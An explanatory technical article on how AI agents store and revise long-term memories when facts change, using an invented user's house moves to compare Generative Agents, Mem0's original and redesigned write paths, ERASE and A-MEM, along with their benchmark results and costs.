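# How AI agents update their stored memories, and how well the updates hold up

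## How an agent stores and revises what it knows

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps or sessions, using tools and stored information. An agent that works with the same person or on the same project for months usually has a memory store, which is text, a database or a graph kept outside the model to carry information from one session to the next. Much of that information goes out of date, such as when a person moves house or a software team switches a service to another port. If the agent only adds to its store, it will eventually hold two answers to the same question, but rewriting the store can lose the right answer.

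Agents store their memories outside the model because using the model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. What a user says on Monday affects the model's output on Tuesday only if a program includes it in the model's input again. Developers could keep retraining the weights, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists the drawbacks: heavy computation, the risk of catastrophic forgetting (new training damages abilities the model already had), and no reliable way to undo a mistake. People can inspect an external text memory, edit it and transfer it to another agent, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out.

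Most long-running agents keep the bulk of their history outside the model's context window and bring back a small part of it for each question. The context window is all the text a model can use while producing a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, compares it to working memory. Windows are now large. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has one of a million tokens (word fragments), according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is around 750,000 English words, which is longer than many personal histories. Most agents still store their history elsewhere because reading code, web pages and tool output all day fills the window quickly, and the Anthropic guide warns that accuracy and recall fall as it fills, an effect known as "context rot".

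### Maya and the York house

Take an invented user called Maya. In January she tells her agent that she lives in Leeds and cycles to work. In June she says she has moved to York. In July she says the York house fell through and she is back in Leeds. An agent with a good memory would answer like this:

| After the message in | Where does Maya live? | Does she cycle to work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | Leeds | Yes |
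| June | York (before that, Leeds) | Unknown; she did when she lived in Leeds |
| July | Leeds again | Probably, though she last said so in January |

The cycling column is hard because Maya never mentions cycling again. York is about 40 kilometres from Leeds, so if her job stayed where it was, the June message probably means she no longer cycles to work. This is an implicit conflict, in which a later statement makes an earlier memory wrong without directly contradicting it. But she may also have changed jobs and cycle to the new one, so the agent should stop asserting that she cycles without recording that she has given it up. In July the January statement becomes the best evidence again, but the agent can use it only if it is still stored.

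The July message also makes it unclear where Maya lived in June. She may have spent some weeks in York, or her June message may have been premature and she never properly moved in. If asked, the agent does best to report what she said and when.

### Finding a record again

Most memory systems find stored text through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity search also computes an embedding for the question and returns the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds the texts that a search returns to the prompt, and the model that answers from them is called the reader. Some systems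 store a knowledge graph instead of loose text, or alongside it. The graph's nodes are entities such as Maya and Leeds, and labelled edges such as "lives in" connect them.

Similarity scores don't show which of two notes is newer. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, gives the example of a note recording that a service runs on port 8000 and a later one recording that it runs on port 8080. A question about the port matches both almost equally well. A contradiction can even resemble the original more than a restatement does, since changing one number is a smaller edit than rephrasing a sentence. Yadav, whose company makes a memory product, measured this on 98 labelled pairs. Contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.812 to the original, compared with 0.800 for duplicates. The gap is small and the sample held only 22 contradictions, but the scores overlapped so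 much that no threshold picked out duplicates with precision above two-thirds.

An early attempt to bring time into the ranking came from Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. They populated a small simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model, and gave every character a "memory stream", a list of plain-language records to which the program only ever added. When a character had to act, the program scored every record:

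$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is a rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up), which the language model assigns once, when the record enters the stream. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record's embedding and that of the current situation. The program rescales each quantity so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, then adds the three. It puts the highest-scoring records into the prompt, as many as fit.

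The catch is in the definition of recency, which counts from the last retrieval and ignores how old the information is. Suppose Maya's agent follows this rule, and ten days after the June message it has to say where she lives. The day before, she asked about a new bicycle chain, and the search brought up the January record because it mentions cycling. Nothing has retrieved the York record yet, so its clock runs from its creation. With invented but plausible ratings and similarities, the scores come out as follows:

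| Record | Hours | Importance | Cosine | Rescaled parts, in the formula's order | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in Leeds, cycles to work | 24 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.00 + 0.33 + 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Has moved to York | 240 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.30 + 1.00 + 0.85 | 2.15 |
| Prefers tea to coffee | 600 | 2 | 0.30 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

Leeds ranks first, even though the model rated the move twice as important, because the bicycle question raised the January record's recency score. If that record had also gone unused for 240 hours, both would have had full marks for recency and York would have won by 2.85 to 2.33. Leeds is now a stale value, one that was once correct but that a newer value has replaced, and each use of it for another purpose moves it back up the list. If the prompt has room for both records, the reader at least has a chance to work out which is current.

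Park and colleagues did have the characters rework their memories in one way. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, the model drew general conclusions from the stored records, and the program added these "reflections" to the stream with pointers to the records that supported them. This is an early form of consolidation, which means rewriting several records into a shorter or more general one. It is a cautious form because the program kept the originals.

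*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use the ranking rule. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) class the original system as static memory because its developers fixed the rules for storing and retrieving in advance, and no outcome could change them. They describe a shift since then towards systems that add, rewrite and delete records as they run.

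### The update loop

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, write the general procedure as two equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

$$z_t = \mathrm{Update}(z_{t-1}, x_t)$$

$$a = \mathrm{LLM}(q, \mathrm{Read}(z_t, q))$$

The new record $x_t$ is a message or the log of a finished task with its outcome. The store contains $z_{t-1}$ before the record arrives and $z_t$ afterwards. When a question $q$ arrives, Read selects part of the store, and the reader, written LLM, produces the answer $a$ from the question and that selection. The steps inside Update are the system's write path, and the steps that serve a question are its read path. In *Generative Agents*, Update does little more than append records to the store, and the sorting happens in Read.

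The loop does not change the reader's weights. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of its definition, in which memory affects behaviour through what the system retrieves. A correct record therefore has no effect on behaviour if Read never returns it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds a policy that governs how Update treats each record, and lets feedback from later tasks change that policy too.

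An update comes down to four decisions.

**What to extract.** Maya's January sentence contains two facts, which a system can store as one record or two. A single record causes problems in June, when one fact goes out of date and the other becomes doubtful. Storing too much fills the store with passing remarks and errors, but storing too little is harder to fix because no later step can reliably recover a detail the system never recorded.

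**The system must decide whether a new statement concerns a stored fact**, which is called same-fact detection. "Has moved to York" and "lives in Leeds" share neither a verb nor a city, yet both are values of Maya's home. Many systems assign each fact a key, such as a person plus an attribute, but a language model invents the keys and does not always give the same fact the same key. On one test stream, Qin and Lu's extractor created 346 keys where 239 would have been enough. When a fact has two keys, an update to one can leave the old value stored under the other. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) compared stores with and without keys that held identical facts. A stale value appeared in 70.3% of prompts from the store without keys and in none of the 1,200 from the store with them. The benchmark revises 80% of its facts, far more than change in most people's lives, so the 70.3% is something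 like a worst case.

The system can overwrite the old value, which deletes it, or invalidate it, which keeps it but marks it as no longer current. It can also keep both values without marking either as outdated, or decide that the new statement only repeats the old one. That last decision would be wrong for Maya's July message. "Back in Leeds" looks like a duplicate of the January record, but a program that discards duplicates without checking which value is current would still list her as living in York.

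A read can give the reader the current value alone, the value with its date, the whole history, or the sentence the fact came from. Yadav found that the reader did worse on detailed facts when it received only a subject–relation–object triple, and recovered when it got the original sentence. Ranking alone cannot decide what to return because, as Murshed (2026) observes in *StaleBench*, every version of a fact matches the person or thing the question names.

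### Three kinds of change

When a new statement conflicts with a stored one, the right response depends on the reason for the conflict. In *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases and warn against keeping the newer statement in all of them.

In supersession, a newer value replaces one that used to be true. After Maya's move from Leeds to York, York is the answer to "where does she live?", and Leeds is the answer to "where did she live in March?" In a correction, the stored value was never true, so the agent shouldn't present it as a fact even when asked about the past. If Maya had typed "York" by mistake, the agent should never report that she lived there. In coexistence, both values are true in different contexts. If Maya had taken a flat in York for weekdays and kept the Leeds house for weekends, the agent should keep both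 records and note when each applies.

Newest-wins gives the correct current fact in the first two cases but cannot distinguish them when someone asks about the past. In the third case, it discards a true fact. It also cannot identify which kind of change Maya's July message is. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests that when the evidence does not settle a conflict, keeping the competing records with their sources may be better than forcing an update. The paper also notes that correcting one record can mean that others need to change. If the agent wrote a summary in June describing Maya as a York resident who needs a new dentist, changing the city in one record does not update the summary.

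### Two design choices

Qin and Lu classify memory systems by whether they determine the current value when a record arrives or when a question is asked, and by whether they keep or erase the old value.

RAG and *Generative Agents* keep every record and leave conflicts to be resolved when someone asks a question. The reader therefore has to resolve the same conflict every time, perhaps differently, and only from the records the search happens to return. Qin and Lu illustrate the weakness with a runner whose best time over five kilometres was 27:12 and is now 25:50. The search favours the old message because it states the time as a plain fact, while the new time appears only in a passing remark about beating a personal best.

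Systems that decide which value to keep when new information arrives, and erase the other, give the reader a single value. Qin and Lu classify Mem0, a widely used memory layer, as one of these systems. If such a system deletes the cycling record in June because York is too far away, it cannot restore the record in July. It also cannot undo a wrong update. Erasing can also reduce accuracy when no fact has changed. When Yadav's system merged near-duplicate records to save space, its accuracy on 50 questions about a project fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

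An agent can avoid that loss by deciding what is current as each message arrives and keeping the values it replaces. Qin and Lu favour this combination, using a graph that links each value to the one it replaced. In their example, a user raises a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000, then retracts the change as a mistake. To restore the $30,000, the system needs both the old figure and a record that the $50,000 replaced it. The weakness of this approach is that if the model misjudges a message when it arrives, every answer that depends on it is wrong until something prompts the model to check again.

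*DISCERN* (2026), by contrast, describes a design that waits until there is a question to answer before choosing between conflicting values. It logs every observation permanently and organises people, dates and conflicts into a graph in advance. The argument for waiting is that the question determines which value is needed. For example, "Where does Maya live?" and "Where should her June post have gone?" use the same records but need different answers. Waiting also lets the agent ask the user or decline to answer, but it adds work to every question.

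The cycling question is hard with either timing. If the system handles it when the message arrives in June, it must recognize that a message about a house affects a record about a bicycle, which in principle means checking each new message against everything it has stored. Handling it at question time requires the reader to have both records, and a search for "does Maya cycle to work?" is unlikely to return a message about York.

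## Mem0: a language model decides what to add, change or delete

Mem0 is a memory layer, software that developers connect to an agent so it can store facts from its conversations and search them later. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) described the original design in *Mem0*. In that design, a language model compares each new fact with similar stored ones and picks one of four operations, which is why Mem0 is grouped with the systems that erase old values. In April 2026 the company behind it, also called Mem0, dropped the comparison, and the software now adds new facts without changing or deleting old ones.

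### From messages to candidate facts

The original write path runs whenever a new pair of messages arrives, normally one from the user and the agent's reply. A first language-model call picks out the facts worth keeping. Its prompt is:

$$P = (S,\ \{m_{t-k}, \ldots, m_{t-2}\},\ m_{t-1},\ m_t)$$

Here $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$ are the new pair, the messages in braces come just before it, and $S$ is a summary of the whole conversation. Chhikara and colleagues set $k$, which controls how far back the prompt reaches, to 10. A background process refreshes the summary from time to time, so extraction never waits for it. The model takes facts only from the new pair and uses the rest to interpret them. In July, for instance, the model can tell from the earlier text which York house Maya means.

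The model outputs a list of short plain-language statements, the candidate facts. Splitting her January sentence into "Lives in Leeds" and "Cycles to work" would be sensible, but the model may not split it.

### Choosing an operation

For each candidate, the program fetches the ten stored memories with the closest embeddings and gives them to the language model along with the candidate. The model replies with a tool call, a structured output that ordinary code can carry out, naming one of four operations:

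| Operation | When the model should choose it | Effect on the store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADD | No stored memory has an equivalent meaning | The program stores the candidate as a new record |
| UPDATE | The candidate adds detail to a stored memory | The candidate replaces the old text, if it holds more information |
| DELETE | The candidate contradicts a stored memory | The program removes the old memory |
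| NOOP | The store already holds the fact, or the fact is irrelevant | None |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did all the language-model work in the experiments.

As Chhikara and colleagues describe it, this second call includes neither the summary nor the recent messages. The model can't determine from "Lives in York" and "Lives in Leeds" whether Maya has moved, corrected a typing error or taken a second home, unless the extractor included that in the candidate.

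In the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the DELETE branch removes the contradicted memory but never stores the fact that contradicted it. If the program followed this literally, Maya's June message would leave her agent with no record of where she lives. The pseudocode only outlines a judgement the model makes in one go, so the running program may differ. But under the update prompt in Mem0's documentation, the model also chooses one operation per new fact, so the agent would store York only if the model chose UPDATE, or if the extractor had produced a second candidate that the model added.

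### Maya's three messages

In January the store is empty, so the model adds whatever the extractor produces. In June the candidate is "Lives in York". Under the paper's definitions, the model should DELETE the Leeds record because York contradicts it, but it could also choose UPDATE and replace Leeds with York. The table shows both outcomes, as well as the case where the extractor stored January's sentence as a single record.

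| After the message in | UPDATE, two records | DELETE, as in the pseudocode | UPDATE, one record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Lives in Leeds; Cycles to work | Lives in Leeds; Cycles to work | Lives in Leeds and cycles to work |
| June | Lives in York; Cycles to work | Cycles to work | Lives in York |
| July | Lives in Leeds; Cycles to work | Lives in Leeds; Cycles to work | Lives in Leeds |

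Every column ends with the right city, which makes the damage easy to miss. In the first column, the July record reads exactly like the January one, but the program wrote it in July, replacing the York text. If Maya asks in August what she said about York, the agent will find no record of it, or of where she lived in March.

The result in the third column is worse because the York update overwrote the cycling fact along with the address, and the July message doesn't mention cycling, so it doesn't restore that fact. The pseudocode guards against this by letting a candidate replace a memory only if the candidate holds more information. But "Lives in York" holds less information than January's two facts, so the guard would keep York out of the store and leave Leeds there as a stale value.

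None of the columns handles the bicycle memory correctly in June. "Cycles to work" either stays in the store unchanged or disappears by accident. A more capable model might detect the implicit conflict, but Mem0 has no operation for marking a memory as doubtful, and the closest one is DELETE.

The open-source package kept a separate history of its operations, as Mem0's release notes show. A developer might trace a deletion in that history, but the agent searches only the current memories.

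### The graph variant

Chhikara and colleagues also tested a version that keeps a knowledge graph alongside the text memories. One model call extracts entities and their types, and another proposes labelled edges between them, such as "lives in" from Maya to York. Before creating a node, the program looks for an existing one with a similar enough embedding, so a mention of Leeds in July reuses the node from January. If a new edge conflicts with an old one, a language model decides whether the old one is obsolete. If it is, the program marks it invalid instead of removing it. After July, the graph would hold two invalid edges, one to Leeds and one to York, and a current edge to Leeds.

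To answer a question, the system follows the edges around the entities in the question and also compares the question's embedding with an embedding of each edge's text. The answering model receives the relations found this way along with the ordinary memories.

Mem0's installable package apparently erased old graph edges until version 1.0.8, although the paper suggests that Mem0 keeps them. The release notes for that version list, among the bug fixes, a switch to soft-deleting graph relationships "instead of hard DELETE". Four releases later, the company removed the external graph store.

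### The 2025 results

Chhikara and colleagues tested both versions on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations between two people, with an average of about 26,000 tokens and 200 questions per conversation. Some questions require a single fact, and others require combining facts from several sessions, working out dates or order, or using outside knowledge. The team left out a fifth type, questions with no answer. A language model marked each reply as correct or wrong, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

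The competitors included Zep (which stores memories in a graph), the open-source library LangMem, the research system A-Mem and ChatGPT's memory feature. The team also tested RAG with fourteen combinations of chunk size and number of chunks, and a baseline that gave the reader model the whole conversation.

| System | Judged correct | Tokens retrieved or supplied | Median time | 95th-percentile time |
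| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole conversation | 72.9% | 26,031 | 9.9 s | 17.1 s |
| Mem0 with graph | 68.4% | 3,616 | 1.1 s | 2.6 s |
| Mem0 | 66.9% | 1,764 | 0.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Zep | 66.0% | 3,911 | 1.3 s | 2.9 s |
| Best RAG setting | 61.0% | two chunks of 256 | 0.8 s | 1.9 s |
| LangMem | 58.1% | 127 | 18.5 s | 60.4 s |
| ChatGPT memory | 52.9% | 4,437 | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| A-Mem | 48.4% | 2,520 | 1.4 s | 4.4 s |

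So Mem0's advantage in 2025 was efficiency. It scored six points lower than reading everything, but used about 7% of the tokens and answered much faster. The times cover searching and answering, but not the model calls that write memories. ChatGPT's time is also understated, because the team extracted its memories beforehand and supplied all of them without a search.

The graph raised the score on questions about time from 55.5% to 58.1%, and on outside-knowledge questions from 72.9% to 75.7%, but lowered scores in the other two categories. ChatGPT's memory scored only 21.7% on time questions, which Chhikara and colleagues attribute to missing timestamps in most of its memories.

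These scores are weak evidence that the four operations help. None of the question types specifically tests facts that changed, and the comparison doesn't include a version of Mem0 with the update step switched off. The marking was also lenient, since the judge was told to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. The company's team ran its rivals' systems itself, and at least one rival has since disputed the comparison.

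### Where the original design is weak

The most serious problem is that the program applies the model's choice immediately, and the store can't undo it. A small model makes this choice for every candidate fact, so even at a low error rate, mistakes accumulate over months of conversation. Mem0's documentation warned developers that badly written update prompts could lead to "deleting valid memories". Errors can also be harder to spot than a missing record. When Murshed ran version 0.1.118 with the open model qwen2.5:14b, some UPDATE operations gave a memory the new statement's identifier but left the old text in place. The same release did rewrite the text with another model, GLM-4.6.

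Some facts only appear to contradict each other. Suppose Maya says in February that she takes the bus when it snows. She could still cycle to work on other days, but a model that sees only the two short statements may decide that the bus has replaced the bicycle. DELETE would then remove a true fact, and Maya might never mention it again.

The third weakness is the search that comes before the decision, because the model can change only the ten memories it receives. With two records in the store, the one about Maya's cycling will be among them. After half a year there may be hundreds, and the ten closest to "Lives in York" could easily all be about houses, cities and moving. If the search misses the record that needs changing, a better model won't help, because it won't receive that record either.

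### Why Mem0 stopped updating and deleting

Mem0's release notes date the change to version 2.0.0 of the Python package, released on 14 April 2026. Murshed tested a later version, 2.0.11, and its log of operations, a two-statement trial and its source code all showed that the decision step was gone.

Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) gives the reasons. The second model call was slow, and it lost information. Overwrites sometimes erased important parts of the original fact, and deletions sometimes removed things that mattered later. In the post's example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco. Replacing the old city with the new one loses the connection between them, which would let an agent work out that "your old neighborhood" means New York.

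Mem0's *Platform*, an upgrade guide for customers of the hosted service, adds that some facts that seemed contradictory were complementary, and that the new version keeps both. It gives a median extraction time of about one second, down from two. The company also argues that a model extracts better memories when it only has to understand the new text and not compare it with stored memories.

The case for keeping everything is strong. The old design had to judge what mattered from a few short statements, before anyone had asked a question, and no later improvement could correct a wrong judgment. When a store keeps everything, a bad answer may come from poor ranking, which a better search can later fix using the same records.

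### The current write path

Mem0's *Open Source*, the guide for people who run the software themselves, sets out the new procedure:

1. The program fetches the ten stored memories most related to the new conversation.
2. One language-model call extracts every distinct new fact. The old memories are in the prompt only to help it avoid duplicates.
3. The program computes embeddings and discards exact duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from the text.
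4. It inserts the remaining facts as new records, then links memories that mention the same person, place or other entity.

After June, Maya's store has records about Leeds, cycling and York. The July update should add a record such as "Moved back to Leeds after the York house fell through", so that the store contains the whole story. The January statement about cycling is also still stored.

But the duplicate checks could still reject the July message. If the extractor shortens it to "Lives in Leeds", the program discards it as a copy of the January record, and York remains the newest address. Mem0's examples of stored memories include details such as the month of a move, which makes an exact match less likely. Even then, the model could skip the fact in step 2 because Leeds already appears in the old memories it is given.

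Mem0 now leaves the choice of the current value until memories are read. The open-source search finds candidates by embedding similarity, then adjusts their order using keyword matches and shared entities. According to the upgrade guide, this brings current information to the top, but none of those three signals shows which of two addresses is newer. Mem0's notes for version 2.0.0 also mention "temporal boosts" without explaining them. The model that answers the question can choose between the two records if it gets both with dates, and the 2025 answer prompt already told it to prefer the most recent memory. According to Murshed, neither release returns the date from which a fact was valid.

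### How much the redesign gained

The company reports that Mem0's score rose from 71.4 to 92.5 on LoCoMo and from 67.8 to 94.4 on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many chat sessions. On the LongMemEval questions about updated facts, the score rose from 79.5 to 93.6.

It's hard to say how much of this comes from keeping old facts, because the same release also introduced the new search and began storing what the agent says, such as a booking confirmation. Storing the agent's statements probably explains most of the largest gain, from 46.4 to 98.2 on questions about those statements. The new system also supplies about 7,000 tokens per question, four times what Mem0 used on LoCoMo in 2025, and Mem0 doesn't report how many tokens the old algorithm used in the new runs. Mem0's package page says the tests allowed up to 200 memories per question, while the open-source default is 20. The tests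 also ran on the hosted service, which has features the open-source package lacks.

Mem0 still has difficulty resolving contradictions. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of one million and ten million tokens, Mem0 reports a score of 35.7 for this task at one million tokens, the lowest of ten categories. The old design has no BEAM score for comparison. In Murshed's small independent test, a reader did better with the old release than with 2.0.11 when every statement gave the subject's full name, but worse with it when later statements shortened the names.

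The company has since added tools for handling old facts when a question arrives. The hosted service has a ranking feature for questions containing phrases such as "right now" or "as of". It also offers an optional "memory decay", which multiplies a memory's score by between 0.3 and 1.5. Mem0 says this favours recently used memories. The same rule kept Leeds on top in *Generative Agents*, so a question about Maya's bicycle could again raise her old address in the ranking.

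Other additions let new memories supersede old ones again, but without erasing them. Mem0's notes describe chains that link a memory to the older ones it superseded, and an option to return only the latest. Deleting a memory can now also delete the older ones in its chain. Otherwise, if Maya deleted the York record in June, her agent could go back to telling people she lives in Leeds. Version 2.2.0 added user profiles, which are summaries that a language model fills in from a person's stored memories. The model may still pick the wrong address for a profile, but the stored memories remain, and the service can generate the profile again from them.

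## ERASE and A-MEM: new information edits what is already stored

The original Mem0 picked one operation for each new fact, so a fact that made several memories wrong would usually change only one of them. Two research systems, ERASE and A-MEM, revisit old records instead. When a statement arrives, ERASE uses a language model to check every related fact in the store, and A-MEM uses one to revise the descriptions of related notes. In principle, either system could change the record about Maya's bicycle in response to her message about a house.

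### The ERASE loop

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, describe ERASE, which they first released as a preprint in June 2024. Its store holds short plain-language facts, each with a history:

$$H = [(\tau_0, v_0), (\tau_1, v_1), \ldots]$$

Each $\tau$ is a date, and each $v$ records whether the fact was true or false on that date. When a new text arrives, such as a news article or part of a conversation, the program takes four steps:

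1. It retrieves the stored facts whose embeddings are close enough to that of the whole text (a similarity above 0.7).
2. It asks a language model, one fact at a time, whether each is still likely to be true. "Reinforce" adds a new "true" date to the history, "no change" leaves the fact alone, and "make false" adds a dated "false".
3. For each fact that has become false, it asks the model for a version that is true now, given the new text and the facts that survived step 2. A rewritten fact replaces the old entry and starts a new history. If no rewrite is possible, the old fact stays in the store, marked false.
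4. It has the model extract the current facts from the new text, and adds them.

To answer a question, the program runs an ordinary similarity search and gives the reader the matching facts with their histories.

Step 3 helps with facts that are only partly wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, the store holds "Mary and Bob work at UPS" and Mary loses her job. The model can rewrite the fact as "Bob works at UPS", whereas deleting it would also remove the record of Bob's job. The same step could keep the cycling half of Maya's January record if the extractor had stored both halves together.

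Marking a fact false is invalidation, but rewriting it is overwriting. Maya's address could go either way (the table leaves out duplicates that step 4 might add):

| After the message in | The model marks old addresses false | The model rewrites them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | Lives in Leeds (true Jan) | Lives in Leeds (true Jan) |
| June | Lives in Leeds (true Jan, false June); Lives in York (true June) | Lives in York (true June) |
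| July | Lives in Leeds (true Jan, false June, true July); Lives in York (true June, false July) | Lives in Leeds (true July) |

The middle column has everything needed to answer questions about March, June or today. But the right-hand column probably shows what would happen, because the program requests a rewrite whenever one is possible, and "Lives in York" is an obvious rewrite.

### Whether ERASE reaches the bicycle

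ERASE stores small separate facts, so "Maya cycles to work" is probably a separate record. The June message can affect that record only if the search retrieves the record and the model then connects the two. In their tests, Li and colleagues found that both steps can fail. When a character, Katie, took a job at a library, the search returned facts about salaries and working hours at the library but missed her old hours and salary. When Olivia changed jobs, the search found "Olivia works from 9 to 17 at her job", but the model answered "no change" because nobody had mentioned her hours.

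The prompt's instructions conflict here. The model should choose "make false" if the new text makes a fact less likely, but it should also assume a fact is still true if nothing contradicts it. The prompt therefore supports either answer about the bicycle, and neither is quite right, because the history can't mark a fact as doubtful. Marking the fact false would at least keep it in the store, so the July message could make it true again if the search found it.

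### What ERASE gained

Li and colleagues built two datasets, together called CLARK, to test this. The news dataset has 1,149 articles covering facts that changed between November 2021 and April 2024, such as who plays for a team or chairs a company, and 1,409 questions. The other has 100 invented conversations, each about 11,000 tokens long and divided into twelve parts. In half of the conversations, the speakers state every consequence of a change. In the other half, they mention only the change, and the system has to work out the consequences from earlier parts.

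The main baselines were RAG over passages, a version that stored extracted facts but never edited them ("Fact-RAG"), and a model given as much of the full text as would fit. These are the conversation scores for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| System | Fact unchanged | One change, stated | Two or more, stated | One change, implied | Two or more, implied |
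| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAG | 86.0 | 56.7 | 50.9 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| Fact-RAG | 82.7 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 18.0 | 30.2 |
| ERASE | 82.0 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 20.1 | 27.2 |
| Whole conversation | 88.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 43.2 | 54.3 |

ERASE beat ordinary RAG by 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral and by 6 to 10 with the smaller Llama 3 8B. Fact-RAG is a fairer comparison because it differs from ERASE only in not editing stored facts. ERASE beat Fact-RAG on stated changes by 5 to 8 points with Mixtral and by about 3 with Llama. Editing made no clear difference on implied changes with either model.

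Reading the whole conversation worked better than any of the memory systems, and 11,000 tokens is short by today's standards. On the news articles, which did not all fit in Mixtral's context window, ERASE beat the long-context approach. Adding ERASE to Self-RAG, a method in which the model critiques what it retrieves, raised accuracy from 36.8% to 47.9%.

Li and colleagues also examined 30 wrong answers from the news test with Llama. The most common cause, in eight cases, was the search missing a fact that needed editing. A better model would not fix those, but it might well do better on cases like Olivia's, and Li and colleagues expected it to.

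### A-MEM's linked notes

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-Mem*, took their design from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping ideas on linked index cards. A-MEM handles each new memory in three stages:

1. **Writing the note.** The program stores the original text and its time. A language model adds keywords, tags and a one-sentence description, and the program computes an embedding from all of this text together.
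2. **Linking.** The program finds the most similar existing notes, and the model decides which of them to link to the new one.
3. **Revising.** The model can rewrite the descriptions and tags of those neighbours in light of the new note. The revised version replaces the old one.

Xu and colleagues call the third stage "memory evolution", which sounds more drastic than it is. The original text and date of each note stay as they were. Suppose Maya's January message is one note, and the June message leads the model to revise it. With invented wording, the result might be:

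| Part of the January note | Before June | After June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | I live in Leeds and cycle to work | I live in Leeds and cycle to work |
| Description | Maya describes her home and her commute | Maya's home and commute before she moved to York |
| Tags | home, cycling, commuting | home, cycling, commuting, relocation |

This revision would help a reader a lot, but nothing in the design requires it. The model could just as easily write "Maya's home life and love of cycling", and both addresses would stay in the store with neither marked as current. A-MEM changes how notes are described and found, but it leaves the reader, which gets each note's text and date, to choose between the two values.

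The bicycle is easier to retrieve in A-MEM than in ERASE because A-MEM keeps the message whole, so a search for notes about where Maya lives also returns the detail about cycling. If she had mentioned the bicycle in a separate message, A-MEM would find that note only if it were among the nearest neighbours of "I've moved to York", which it might not be.

When a search finds a note, A-MEM also fetches the notes linked to it. The question "does Maya cycle to work?" could therefore bring up both the January note and the linked note about her move to York, which a plain similarity search would probably miss. The reader would still have to infer that the move makes the commute doubtful, the kind of implied change that the STALE and MEME benchmarks test. In July, the phrase "before she moved to York" also becomes misleading unless the model revises the description again.

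### What the links and revisions add

Xu and colleagues tested A-MEM on LoCoMo, the set of long conversations that Mem0 also used. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives their main results with GPT-4o-mini, including two versions of A-MEM with parts removed. MemGPT is a system in which the agent manages its own notes.

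| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Temporal | Open-domain | Unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole conversation | 25.0 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 40.4 | 69.2 |
| MemGPT | 26.7 | 25.5 | 9.2 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| A-MEM | 27.0 | 45.9 | 12.1 | 44.7 | 50.0 |
| A-MEM without revision | 21.4 | 31.2 | 10.1 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| A-MEM without links or revision | 9.7 | 24.6 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 15.3 |

Links account for most of the improvement in four of the five categories, and revision adds a further 2 to 15 points. With small open models of one to three billion parameters, A-MEM beat every baseline in every category. With the stronger GPT-4o, giving the model the whole conversation worked better than A-MEM on open-domain and unanswerable questions.

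I would expect higher numbers in the bottom row, because a system without links or revision can still search its annotated notes by similarity.

In the rival Mem0 team's tests on the same conversations, plain RAG did better than A-MEM. As with Mem0, A-MEM's LoCoMo scores are weak evidence of how well it updates stored memories.

### The cost of checking the neighbours

ERASE asks about each neighbour separately, so the number of model calls grows with the number of facts retrieved. A-MEM's equations also revise one neighbour at a time, but its released code does not. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the code makes two calls per memory, one to write the note and one to handle all the links and revisions together. If two of the retrieved facts turn out to be false, a write needs this many calls:

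| Neighbours | ERASE | A-MEM, as in the equations | A-MEM, as in the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 13 | 12 | 2 |
| 40 | 43 | 42 | 2 |

A-MEM's second call still gets longer with each neighbour, but it includes the new message only once, while ERASE repeats the new text in every check. ERASE's similarity threshold also doesn't limit the number of neighbours, so writes can require more computation as the store fills with related facts.

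Li and colleagues found that ERASE used about 42,000 tokens to add one part of a conversation, about 45 times the length of that part. Answering a question then took 1,700 tokens, compared with 7,300 for rereading the whole conversation. ERASE therefore uses fewer tokens overall than rereading once people ask about eight questions for every addition. Li and colleagues argue that questions far outnumber additions in practice, and compare Google's 8.5 billion daily searches with 252,000 new websites a day. That may hold for a public knowledge base, but Maya could easily send her agent dozens of messages for every question that depends on an old message.

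In their 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues report a total of 28 million tokens for the conversation dataset with ERASE and 102 million with full rereading. The ERASE figure seems to count only one addition per conversation. Counting all twelve parts would raise it to about 74 million, a much smaller saving.

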